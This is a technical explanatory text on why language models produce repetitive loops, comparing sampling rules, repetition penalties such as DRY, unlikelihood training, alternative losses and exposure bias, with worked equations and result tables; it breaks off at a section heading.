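Suppose a model is given "The whale swam toward the" and assigns probabilities to five possible next tokens. The entropy of this distribution is 1.92 bits. The token "shore" has a surprisal of 1 bit, 0.92 below the entropy, while "boat" has a surprisal of 2.32 bits, only 0.40 above it.

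| Next token | Model | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p, β = 0.25 | Typical, τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shore | 50% | 71.4% | 52.6% | 58.8% | 0 |
| boat | 20% | 28.6% | 21.1% | 23.5% | 57.1% |
| ice | 15% | 0 | 15.8% | 17.6% | 42.9% |
| reef | 10% | 0 | 10.5% | 0 | 0 |
| moon | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens in every context, although the number of reasonable next words varies. Dozens of nouns might be reasonable after "The whale swam toward the", but only one or two words are after "the United States of". Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling so that the number of tokens it keeps grows and shrinks with the model's uncertainty. Min-p also adapts, by scaling its cutoff with the top token's probability.

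Locally typical sampling is the only one of the four that can exclude the most probable token, as it does with "shore" in the table. It is based on the idea that people choose words that carry about as much information as the context leads the reader to expect. Meister and colleagues tested it on summaries and stories. The text it produced repeated about as much as human text did and was competitive in quality with text from nucleus and top-k sampling.

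Min-p's developers presented it as a way to keep creative text coherent at high temperatures. In 2025, other researchers re-examined the evidence and disputed that it improved quality or diversity over the older rules. The dispute was mostly about creative writing and general benchmarks, which provide little evidence about loops.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, offer a mathematical reason why truncation works. Write $p^*$ for the true probability of a token and $\hat p$ for the model's estimate. Suppose the model never underestimates the logarithm of a true probability by more than δ, so that $\hat p\ge e^{-\delta}p^*$ for every token. All the tokens other than *v* then have a combined estimated probability of at least $e^{-\delta}(1-p^*(v))$. Since the estimates add up to 1, that limits what is left for *v*:

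$$\hat p(v)\le 1-e^{-\delta}\bigl(1-p^*(v)\bigr)\le p^*(v)+1-e^{-\delta}$$

Because a model's estimates sum to 1, a model that never underestimates a token's probability by much can't overestimate one by much either. If every estimate is at least 95% of the true probability, a token that could never come next gets an estimate of at most 5%. Sampling only tokens with estimates above 5% would exclude every such token, including "moon" in the example if no writer would ever use it there. It would also exclude any good token with an estimate below 5%.

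Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these errors to the network's architecture. A model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every possible probability distribution over those tokens. Its approximation can give some impossible tokens a positive probability. This explains why truncation prevents nonsense, but not why it would prevent loops, since the next token of a loop is usually the most probable one, which truncation always keeps. In the extreme case, truncation keeps only one token at every step, which is the same as greedy decoding.

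### When truncation removes the way out

Decoding methods that exclude tokens can also exclude the one that ends the text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) prove in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling can all produce endless text from a model that always stops under unmodified sampling.

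Suppose the end token has a 1% probability at every step and is always the least probable token. Unmodified sampling from the model then stops after 100 tokens on average, reaches 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 runs, and has zero probability of continuing forever. Nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.95 drops the end token at every step, because the other tokens' probabilities already add up to 99%, so the text never ends.

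The proof constructs a model with this property, so it establishes that the problem can occur but not how often. Welleck and colleagues also found runaway texts in models trained on Wikipedia articles. One of their remedies is to keep the end token available at every step, even if the rule would otherwise exclude it. This guarantees that the text eventually ends if the model always gives that token at least some fixed minimum probability, though the text may reach the length limit first. Another remedy changes the model so that the probability of ending rises as the text gets longer.

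Truncation can remove the other tokens that would break a loop in the same way. Suppose a loop has raised the probability of its next token to 97%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 then keeps only that token, and so do min-p and locally typical sampling with the settings in the table. Locally typical sampling keeps it because the entropy has fallen too, which makes the predictable token the typical one. Chen and Wang call a position locked when the sampler has no other token to draw. For nucleus sampling with *p* above 0.5, they prove that a position is locked exactly when the loop's next token has a probability of at least *p*.

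A sampler locks a repeated span when it leaves only one token to choose from at every position through the last ten measured repetitions. In the repeated-text experiment with eleven models, nucleus sampling at 0.9 locked 71% to 100% of the spans, depending on the model. Min-p at 0.1 locked 85% to 100%, and unmodified sampling locked none. Lowering the temperature makes a lock more likely if the software applies it before truncation. At temperature 0.7, a token needs an original probability of only about 82% to lock a 0.9 nucleus.

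Locks matter less in practice than these percentages suggest, because loops often reach the length limit without one. At temperature 0.6, adding the recommended truncation raised the number of structured outputs that looped until the length limit only from 53 to 59 of 360 for Qwen3-4B, and from 40 to 54 for Llama-3.1-8B. Raising the temperature to 1 without truncation had a larger effect and eliminated these loops in Llama. But Llama then produced only 47% of the requested items on average, compared with 66% under its usual settings.

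### Penalties for repeated tokens

Instead of changing which tokens survive, a sampler can lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Several such penalties are common, and all of them act on the model's raw scores, called logits, before the software converts these to probabilities:

- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has appeared.
- A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each time the token has appeared.
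- A multiplicative repetition penalty divides a positive score by a number such as 1.2 and multiplies a negative score by it.
- No-repeat n-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence of *n* tokens already in the text.

The multiplicative penalty is flawed because its strength depends on where zero falls on the model's scoring scale, which has no meaning for the text. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, since only the differences between scores matter. But dividing by a penalty of 1.2 lowers a score of 4 by 0.67 and a score of 14 by 2.33.

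Chen and Wang show that a penalty's ability to break an established loop depends on whether the penalty keeps growing. Subtracting 1 from a token's score divides its odds by about 2.7. A fixed presence penalty of 1 therefore raises the probability needed for a lock under nucleus sampling at 0.9 from 90% to about 96%. Many loops soon pass that level because each repetition makes the next more likely. In ten of the eleven models, between 77% and 100% of the repeated spans stayed locked under this penalty.

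A frequency penalty that counts tokens over the whole text grows with each repetition, and in these tests it had ended every loop by the end. But many programs count only the most recent tokens. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, counts the last 64 by default. A token can appear at most 64 times in that window, so the penalty stops growing and a loop can continue despite it.

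A penalty that grows each time a word is used also suppresses words that the text needs to repeat. A long list needs the same commas and field names throughout, but the penalty makes them less likely after each use. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote structured outputs with a full-text frequency penalty of 0.1, loops that reached the length limit fell from 54 to 7. But the average share of requested items it produced also fell, from 66% to 43%, and less than 5% of its outputs in JSON, a common format for structured data, were valid.

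### DRY: penalizing repeated strings

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would extend a string that the text already contains. Suppose the text so far is "the old red boat sank and the old red". The last three words have appeared before, followed by "boat", so DRY lowers the score of "boat" and leaves every other word alone. For a match of *n* tokens, it subtracts

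$$\lambda\,b^{\,n-a}\quad\text{if }n\ge a$$

The usual settings are λ = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *a* = 2. If each word is one token, the match here has length 3 and the penalty is 1.4, which divides the odds of "boat" by about 4. The model can therefore still repeat a short phrase, but a match of ten tokens brings a penalty of 70, which makes copying any further practically impossible.

Text often needs to repeat its formatting, so DRY has exceptions called sequence breakers. By default, these are tokens that contain a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. DRY never penalizes them, and a match can't extend across one. This lets a play script start many lines with the same speaker's name without a growing penalty.

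*Don't Repeat Yourself*, an August 2026 paper whose authors include the inventor of DRY, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, tests the method on nine kinds of prompts. Its main measure is the share of steps at which the chosen token extends an earlier string of at least four tokens. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the rates were:

| Method | Steps that extend an earlier string |
|---|---|
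| No penalty | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| No-repeat n-gram blocking | 4.3% |

DRY reduced the repetition rate by 47%. A control that changed scores equally often without looking for matches left the rate at 12.1%, so the benefit comes from finding the repeated string, not from changing scores alone. The measure does favor DRY, because it counts exactly the event DRY penalizes, and it counts harmless repeats along with loops.

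A human study gives more independent support. Three annotators compared each of 600 pairs of outputs. They judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons, worse in 7% and no different in the rest. They preferred DRY's formatting to the multiplicative penalty's in 64% of comparisons and preferred the multiplicative penalty's in 8%. Some annotators noted broken bulleted lists or wrong speaker names in outputs generated with the multiplicative penalty.

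DRY also roughly halved the measured rate in two larger models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters. The smaller of the two, Llama-3-70B, kept its scores on tests of conversation, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. No-repeat blocking, which had the lowest rate in the table, reduced the same model's scores on the knowledge and mathematics tests by more than ten percentage points. The paper concludes that DRY is safe to leave on by default.

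### Where DRY fails

Chen and Wang's October 2026 study challenges that advice. They found that loops are more common in structured output, such as JSON records, tables, logs and lists of dialogue, than in prose, and DRY's exceptions make it least effective there. Under the recommended settings without DRY, Qwen3-4B looped in 20.8% of structured outputs and in none of its prose. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16.1% of structured outputs and 7.2% of prose.

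Structured text is full of sequence breakers. In a JSON record, quotation marks and colons surround almost every value, so a match never gets long. If the longest stretch without a breaker has *g* tokens, the match can cover at most *g* − 1 of them, and the penalty can never exceed

$$\lambda\,b^{\,g-1-a}$$

With the usual settings, this limit is 4.3 for a stretch of six tokens, 7.5 for seven and 13.1 for eight. The penalty stays the same after the second copy, however many times the loop repeats.

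Chen and Wang tested the limit by inserting a colon at regular intervals into repeated sentences. When the colons were six tokens apart, 61% of the spans that nucleus sampling had locked stayed locked under DRY. At eight tokens apart, only 0.2% did. With semicolons, which aren't breakers, no spans stayed locked at any spacing. The pattern also appeared when six models wrote freely with DRY on, as none of the 199 loops had a stretch longer than seven tokens between breakers.

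The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Chen and Wang's structured outputs, DRY reduced loops by about two fifths in both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to the reductions in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. Chen and Wang add that the remaining loops are of a particular kind, and that a stronger penalty would barely affect the shortest stretches. Removing the breakers eliminated the loops but cut the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% for Qwen and from 27% to 11% for Llama, so it isn't a good solution either.

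The bigger disagreement is about reasoning. Chen and Wang ran two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder math problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy without DRY | Accuracy with DRY | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | −14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −5.1 |
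| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −11.4 |

A derivation has to repeat its expressions exactly, but the DRY sampling penalty penalizes a repeated string from its third token. In one problem, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. In many others, it reached the length limit before giving an answer.

This seems to contradict the result for Llama-3-70B, whose GSM8K accuracy stayed at about 92% with DRY. Part of the difference comes from how far back DRY looks for matches. The August paper set this range to 1,024 tokens, and Chen and Wang set it to 4,096. When they reduced it to 1,024, Qwen regained 5 points on MATH-500 but remained 9.2 points below its accuracy without DRY. The larger model may also cope better with the penalty, and it was tested only on the easier benchmark. DRY's safety for reasoning remains unproven outside the conditions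 of the August test because no one has yet tried it with a large model on long, difficult problems.

Chen and Wang propose a penalty based on the number of copies rather than their length. If the last 24 tokens have appeared before, the method counts how often each candidate token followed them. The penalty is 0.8 once a continuation has occurred twice, and it triples with each further occurrence. Breakers don't interrupt the count, so the penalty keeps growing during a JSON loop until the copies fill the searched text.

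They tested this on 1,800 structured outputs from five models. With DRY alone, 167 outputs contained a loop, and 150 of those looped until the length limit. Adding the count penalty reduced these figures to 34 and 0. Using it in place of DRY's length-based penalty left 92 loops, only one of which reached the limit, and kept accuracy on the mathematics tests within about one point of the accuracy with no penalty. The count penalty takes effect only after a loop has appeared, so it allows more short loops but interferes less with ordinary reuse.

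Neither method handles requests for repetition well. Chen and Wang asked the models to copy a given sentence, paragraph or chorus a set number of times, and DRY reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. On tasks that required the same long note in every record, the models sometimes inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided the match but made those copies inexact. The count penalty alone recovered about half of the lost successes on a stricter version of the copying test.

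## Whether likelihood training is at fault

Changing the decoding rule can prevent most loops but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues argued that those probabilities are wrong and that likelihood training is a primary reason. They accepted that the network's architecture and the nature of human language might also contribute.

Part of the case against likelihood training is that the loss at each position depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next, not on whether another word ranks above it. If that probability is 0.3, the loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.2, whether the other 0.7 is spread thinly over a thousand words or a single repeated word has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the true word in the first case and the repeated word in the second.

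The loss also does not measure the quality of a whole passage, so errors can build up when the model continues its own writing.

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103 and compared its top prediction with the real next word throughout held-out articles. The top prediction had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the real word. Every prediction followed human text, so the model favored repeats even when it was not continuing its own output.

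But this comparison uses only the model's top predictions, which can repeat more often than real text even if the model is perfect. Suppose that at every position a single word from earlier in the text has a 60% chance of coming next, and all the alternatives are new words. A perfect model's top prediction would always be a repeat, although only 60% of the real words would be. A fairer test would add up the probability the model gives to all recent words at each position and compare the average with 49%.

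### What likelihood training aims for

The main defense of likelihood training is that its ideal result is a perfect copy of the human distribution. Let *P* be the distribution of human text and *Q* the model's. The average loss on human text splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)]=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The entropy of human text, *H(P)*, doesn't depend on the model, so minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) notes. The divergence is zero only when *Q* equals *P*. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect optimization, samples from the model would loop exactly as often as human text does. Greedy decoding might still loop, because even a perfect model's most likely next tokens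 can be repetitive.

Real models fall short of this ideal, and likelihood training penalizes some shortfalls far more than others. A model might match human text perfectly except that it has moved 1% of its probability from real texts to loops that nobody would write. Each real text would then be 0.99 times as probable as before, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per text. If the texts are 1,000 tokens long, a perplexity of 25 would rise only to 25.00025, even though one sample in every hundred would be a loop.

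Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, and Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, both object to likelihood training on these grounds. They consider two other ways to measure the distance between the distributions. The reverse divergence swaps the roles of *P* and *Q*, so it weights each error by how often the model would write that text. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

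$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The three measures treat opposite errors very differently:

| Error in an otherwise perfect model | Likelihood (forward KL) | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1% of its probability to loops nobody writes | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 |
| Gives no probability to 1% of human writing | infinite | 0.01 | 0.01 |

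Likelihood training forces a model to cover everything in its data, even if that means giving some probability to text that no person would write. The loss is an even weaker measure of how the model behaves inside a loop. Human text almost never contains the same sentence three times in a row, so the model's predictions after three copies barely affect its average loss.

This argument explains how loops could survive likelihood training, but it doesn't fit the best-known case, GPT-2 Large, very well. The model looped under greedy decoding, but its unmodified samples looped no more often than human text, so it hadn't moved much probability to loops, at least within 200 tokens. The argument better fits GPT-2's incoherent samples and newer models such as Qwen3-4B that sometimes loop even under unmodified sampling.

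### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues proposed adding a second term to the loss that lowers the probability of unwanted words. In the token-level version, the loss at position *t* is

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log p(x_t)-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss for the true next word, $x_t$. The set $C_t$ contains every earlier word in the text except $x_t$, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a word in $C_t$ adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01.

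Ordinary likelihood training raises the score of the true word and lowers every other word's score in proportion to its probability. With α = 1 and one unwanted word, the new term doubles the downward push on that word and weakens the push on the others. Once the unwanted word's probability passes 0.5, the push on the others reverses and all their scores rise, with the true word's score rising most.

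The sequence-level version trains the model on its own text, which it generates by continuing a 50-word opening for 100 words with greedy decoding. Wherever a word belongs to a sequence that has already appeared in the continuation, training adds the penalty −log(1 − *p*) for that word. This takes only 1,500 updates after the main training, and about half of them still use the original loss.

The table shows results on Wikitext-103. The two middle columns show the share of four-word sequences that were repeats. The last column shows how often the model's top prediction, given human text, was a word that had already appeared in that text, averaged over several window lengths.

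| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Perplexity | Top predictions that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 | 62.7% |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 | 57.7% |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 | 60.9% |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 | 55.9% |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – | 48.7% |

Sequence-level training alone cut repetition under greedy decoding by more than two thirds, with almost no change in perplexity. It also cut GPT-2's repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%.

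Human judges also preferred the new models. Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations written with beam search and chose the more natural one. They preferred sequence-level training to likelihood training alone in 71% of comparisons, and the combination of both penalties in 82%. They preferred the token-level penalty alone in 57%, which was not statistically significant. Crowdworkers preferred the combination to nucleus sampling from the likelihood-trained model in 59% of comparisons, which was also not significant, but language researchers preferred it in 83% of a smaller set.

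Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) found larger drawbacks when they applied both penalties to the smallest GPT-2 in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*. Repetition under greedy decoding fell from 62.1% to 8.0%, but perplexity rose from 24.32 to 28.57. Graders also rated the penalized model's nucleus samples less coherent than the likelihood-trained model's, at 2.59 compared with 2.92 on a five-point scale.

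### Whether the fix identifies the cause

The success of unlikelihood training is weaker evidence against the likelihood objective than Welleck and colleagues took it to be. A penalty aimed directly at repetition could suppress loops whatever their cause. Sampling also removes nearly all of GPT-2's loops, so by the same reasoning greedy decoding would be at fault.

The token-level penalty can even make a correct model incorrect. Suppose the next word is always either "sea", which the text has already used, or "ice", which it hasn't, and "sea" is right 60% of the time. Likelihood training gives "sea" a probability of 60%. Now add the penalty with α = 1. When "ice" is the true word, training penalizes "sea" as well as rewarding "ice". If *s* is the probability of "sea", the average loss becomes

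$$-0.6\log s-0.8\log(1-s)$$

This is lowest at *s* = 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. Greedy decoding now outputs "ice", and the text repeats less, but only because the model underestimates how often people repeat the word. Such an improvement doesn't show whether the original 60% was wrong.

The sequence-level result is better evidence because perplexity didn't get worse. But the last column of the table is evidence against part of the original criticism of likelihood training. After sequence-level training, the model's own writing looped far less, yet its top predictions following human text were repeats almost as often as before (60.9%, compared with 62.7%). Excess repetition in the top predictions therefore can't be the main cause of the loops. The change in how the model continues its own text seems to matter more.

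The experiment does establish a narrower claim, which Welleck and colleagues also make, that the likelihood objective doesn't constrain the model enough. Two models with nearly the same perplexity, and therefore nearly the same likelihood loss, differed threefold in how much they repeated under greedy decoding.

The same kind of penalty also works when the main loss isn't ordinary likelihood. In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, He, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems by self-distillation. The model writes an answer, and a frozen copy of it that has seen the reference solution supplies target probabilities for each next token. Some of the resulting models' answers still ran to the length limit, often in loops. The researchers collected repeated segments from the original model's answers and added an unlikelihood penalty on the third copy of each.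 The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 7.55% to 2.92%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 22.99% to 23.66%. Likelihood training could still be a cause, since it had shaped the model earlier, but we can't infer from the penalty's success which loss is at fault.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later research instead attributes the benefit of unlikelihood training to penalizing repetition in the training data.

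### Losses that don't mention repetition

A cleaner test would replace the likelihood loss with another loss that has no term for repetition. If the loops disappeared, it would be much more likely that the likelihood loss causes them.

Both of the 2023 papers on divergences attempted something close to this. Neither could calculate its preferred measure directly, because nobody knows the true probability of a human text. Both ended up with an approximation that multiplies the ordinary loss for each token by a weight *w*, which depends on the probability *p* that the model already gives that token:

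$$w_{\text{MixCE}}=\eta+(1-\eta)\,p,\qquad w_{\text{TaiLr}}=\frac{p}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,p}$$

Ji and colleagues call their method TaiLr. With γ = 0.1, a token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.09. The model therefore learns less from tokens it considers very unlikely, which may be noise in the data. Setting η = 1 or γ = 0 restores ordinary likelihood training.

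In *MixCE*, Zhang and colleagues compared likelihood training with MixCE training on GPT-2 Large. On Wikipedia text, MixCE training raised MAUVE, the measure of similarity to human writing, from 0.75 to 0.95 for unmodified samples, although perplexity worsened from 18.24 to 23.44. Human judges preferred the MixCE samples in 135 comparisons and the likelihood samples in 85, with 95 ties. The advantage nearly vanished once both models used carefully tuned nucleus sampling, and the MixCE models still looped under greedy decoding.

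Ji and colleagues first tested their method, TaiLr, on artificial data, where they knew the true probability of every text. They corrupted texts up to 30 times each by repeating, deleting or replacing words. The likelihood-trained model overestimated the probability of the corrupted texts, and its error grew with length, while the TaiLr model's error stayed nearly constant. This supports the claim that likelihood training gives too much probability to bad text, though the test mixed repetition with other kinds of damage.

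The effect on repetition in real stories was small. With nucleus sampling, the share of tokens that had already appeared among the previous eight fell from 10.3% to 9.7%. A competing method, GOLD, which approximates the reverse divergence more fully, raised the share to 28.2%. When an objective strongly penalizes implausible text, a model can do well on it by writing a few safe things repeatedly.

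MixCE's weight at η = 0 and TaiLr's weight at γ = 1 both equal *p*, which makes training equivalent to minimizing −*p* instead of −log *p*. That loss is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the most common next token, which would make sampling behave like greedy decoding. MixCE degenerated at η = 0, and TaiLr's story quality fell quickly as γ approached 1.

Interest in the −*p* loss has nevertheless revived for training reasoning models. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the likelihood loss on worked solutions of three lengths. The −*p* loss did better on simple solutions, which averaged 426 tokens, but its accuracy dropped steeply on complex ones, which averaged 9,062. After training on the complex set with the −*p* loss, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each averaged more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 14,000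 and 13,000 respectively with the likelihood loss.

Yu and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly each loss responds to improbable tokens. The gradient of −log *p* is 1/*p* times that of −*p*, so the likelihood loss pushes 100 times as hard on a token with probability 0.01. In long solutions, such tokens include those that begin a change of approach and perhaps the token that ends the text. The figures measure length, not loops, so some of the extra text may have been new. But they don't support the idea that moving away from likelihood training makes a model better at stopping.

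Losses with the same optimum can still produce different results in training. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) compares the logarithmic score used in likelihood training with the Brier and spherical scores, all of which are optimized when the model matches the data distribution exactly. Among models trained from scratch on translation and summarization, those trained with the logarithmic score performed best, and those trained with the Brier score learned slowest. The training settings came from earlier work with the logarithmic score, which may have given that score an advantage.

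Models called HAPAX, whose training suppresses copying from earlier in the text, test the role of copying more directly. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, they copied verbatim 66% less than ordinary models and still did better on 13 of 21 tasks that required learning an abstract pattern from examples. This shows that training can weaken copying without ruining other abilities, but not whether it also prevents loops in long, free writing.

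These experiments suggest that likelihood training permits repetition but does not cause it on its own. It lets models assign probability to bad text and penalizes them very little for doing so. But general alternatives that reduce this probability have done little to prevent loops, and the largest reductions in repetition have come from training that targets it explicitly. Greedy decoding still produces repetition in recent work. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 35.8% of four-token sequences in its baseline model's greedy output were repeats.

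### The theory of overly similar representations

Su and colleagues proposed that repetition comes instead from overly similar representations inside the network. A representation is a list of numbers that a language model computes for each token in a text and uses to predict the next token. In the smallest GPT-2, the representations of different tokens in a sentence pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Su and colleagues argued that a model with such similar representations would naturally repeat words. They attributed the similarity at least partly to likelihood training.

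Their remedy, SimCTG, adds a penalty to the likelihood loss for each pair of different tokens:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \rho-1+s(h_i,h_j)\bigr)$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of the two representations. With the usual setting of ρ = 0.5, the penalty applies only when *s* is above 0.5.

They combined this with a decoding rule called contrastive search. It considers the few most probable next tokens and gives each candidate *v* the score

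$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v)-\alpha\max_j s(h_v,h_j)$$

The second term uses the candidate's greatest similarity to any earlier token. With α = 0.6, a repeated word with a probability of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.25. A new word with a probability of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.4 scores −0.20, so the rule chooses the new word.

The share of repeated four-token sequences on Wikitext-103 separates the effects of the two changes:

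| Training | Greedy decoding | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 62.1% | 32.4% |
| Likelihood and similarity penalty | 60.2% | 0.3% |

Penalizing similarity between representations barely changed greedy repetition, which suggests that the similarity did not cause the loops. The penalty helped mainly by making the similarities more informative for a decoding rule that used them to avoid repeats.

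Two of the original researchers, Su and Collier, soon revised the theory's main premise. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022), they measured the representations of 38 models in 16 languages, with 117 million to 30 billion parameters, and found the problem only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2. GPT-2 Large did not have it, yet it still looped under greedy decoding. It scored 5.4% on a diversity measure that falls as phrases repeat, compared with 93.6% under nucleus sampling and 92.5% under contrastive search, without any extra training.

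Loops can therefore occur without overly similar representations, and likelihood training does not always produce such representations. *news-crawler-LM* (2026), which describes a small model for extracting news from web pages, still adds the similarity penalty to the likelihood loss to reduce repetitive output.

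## Exposure bias: continuing from the model's own output

During likelihood training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it generates text, the context includes its own earlier choices, which together can be unlike any human text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, trace the idea to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on a self-driving vehicle. A network that learns by watching a good driver rarely sees the vehicle drift off course, so it may not learn how to steer back after its own small mistakes.

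The mismatch does harm only if the model predicts worse after its own text than after human text. Let $\ell(c)$ be the KL divergence between human writers' next-token probabilities after a context *c* and the model's. The cost of exposure bias per token is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\,\sim\,\text{own text}}[\ell(c)]-\mathbb{E}_{c\,\sim\,\text{human text}}[\ell(c)]$$

The second term is ordinary prediction error, which every imperfect model has even when the context is human text. A model can also fail to learn the right next step at all. In a path-finding puzzle by Bachmann and Nagarajan, for example, training on correct paths doesn't teach the model to choose the first move. This failure occurs even when the context is correct, so it isn't exposure bias.

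A model can still predict well in an unusual context. Greedy decoding from a perfect model of the biased coin produces an improbably long run of heads, but the model's prediction for the next toss is correct. Exposure bias does damage when decoding leads to unfamiliar contexts and the model predicts badly in them.

### How errors could compound

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage this could do to any system that learns by imitation. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, apply their result to language models. If a model makes an average of ε mistakes per token in human contexts, its expected total over *T* tokens of its own writing satisfies

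$$T\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{expected mistakes}\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon$$

At the lower limit, a mistake has no effect on later tokens. The upper limit allows for a model that never recovers, so that one mistake spoils everything after it. With one mistake per 1,000 tokens (ε = 0.001), the totals are:

| Length in tokens | Mistakes have no later effect | 10% chance of recovering at each token | Never recovers | Upper limit |
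|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 70.5 | 160 |

Without recovery, doubling the length roughly quadruples the expected number of mistakes. The upper limit is higher because ε is only an average. If all the risk in a 200-token text fell on the first token, that token would have a 20% chance of being wrong, and a mistake there would make all 200 tokens wrong, giving an expected 40 mistakes. But even a modest chance of recovery makes the total grow in proportion to length again.

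The theorem also assumes that the error at each step is at most 1. Arora and colleagues measure error with the KL divergence because human text has no single correct next token. The KL divergence can exceed 1, so the upper limit is a rough guide for language models, not a guarantee. A "mistake" here is any departure from human writing, so the argument doesn't predict repetition in particular.

### Scheduled sampling and its flaw

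An obvious remedy is to give the model some of its own predictions as input during training. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) did this in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each position, the model receives the true previous word with probability *q*, and otherwise a word drawn from its own predictions. In both cases, it has to predict the next word of the original human text. *q* starts at 1 and decreases gradually during training, because an untrained model's words are close to random.

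In photo captioning, the method raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6 and helped the researchers win a 2015 contest. Replacing words at random, without using the model's predictions, also raised BLEU, to 29.2, so part of the benefit may come from training on noisier contexts. Showing the model only its own words from the start of training reduced BLEU to 11.2.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling trains a model toward the wrong distribution. Suppose half of all training texts say "black coffee" and half say "green tea". When training on "green tea", the method sometimes replaces "green" with the model's own guess, "black". The model is still trained to predict "tea" next, so it learns that "tea" can follow "black", although no training text says "black tea".

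In symbols, when the model supplies the first word *z*, the loss for the second word becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(x_2)\,\|\,Q(x_2\mid z)\bigr)$$

The target $P(x_2)$ doesn't depend on *z*. If the model always supplies the first word, the best it can do is predict "coffee" and "tea" with equal probability after either first word. If it supplies the word half the time, its best prediction is a 75% probability of "coffee" after "black", when the correct probability is 100%. Likelihood training with unlimited data would learn the correct probability.

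Scheduled sampling therefore pushes a model to ignore what it has written. Earlier mistakes would have little effect on such a model, but only because it wouldn't be using the earlier text. Huszár suspected that the method had worked for captions because training stopped before the model reached this solution.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) argued that methods such as scheduled sampling still train the model one word at a time, without supervising the whole sequence. It proposed using reinforcement learning instead. The model writes a complete output, the output is scored, and training raises or lowers the probability of the model's choices according to the score. Because the score applies to what the model wrote, there is no mismatched target. Sequence-level unlikelihood training also uses the model's own text, but it penalizes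 repetition directly.

### Whether models recover

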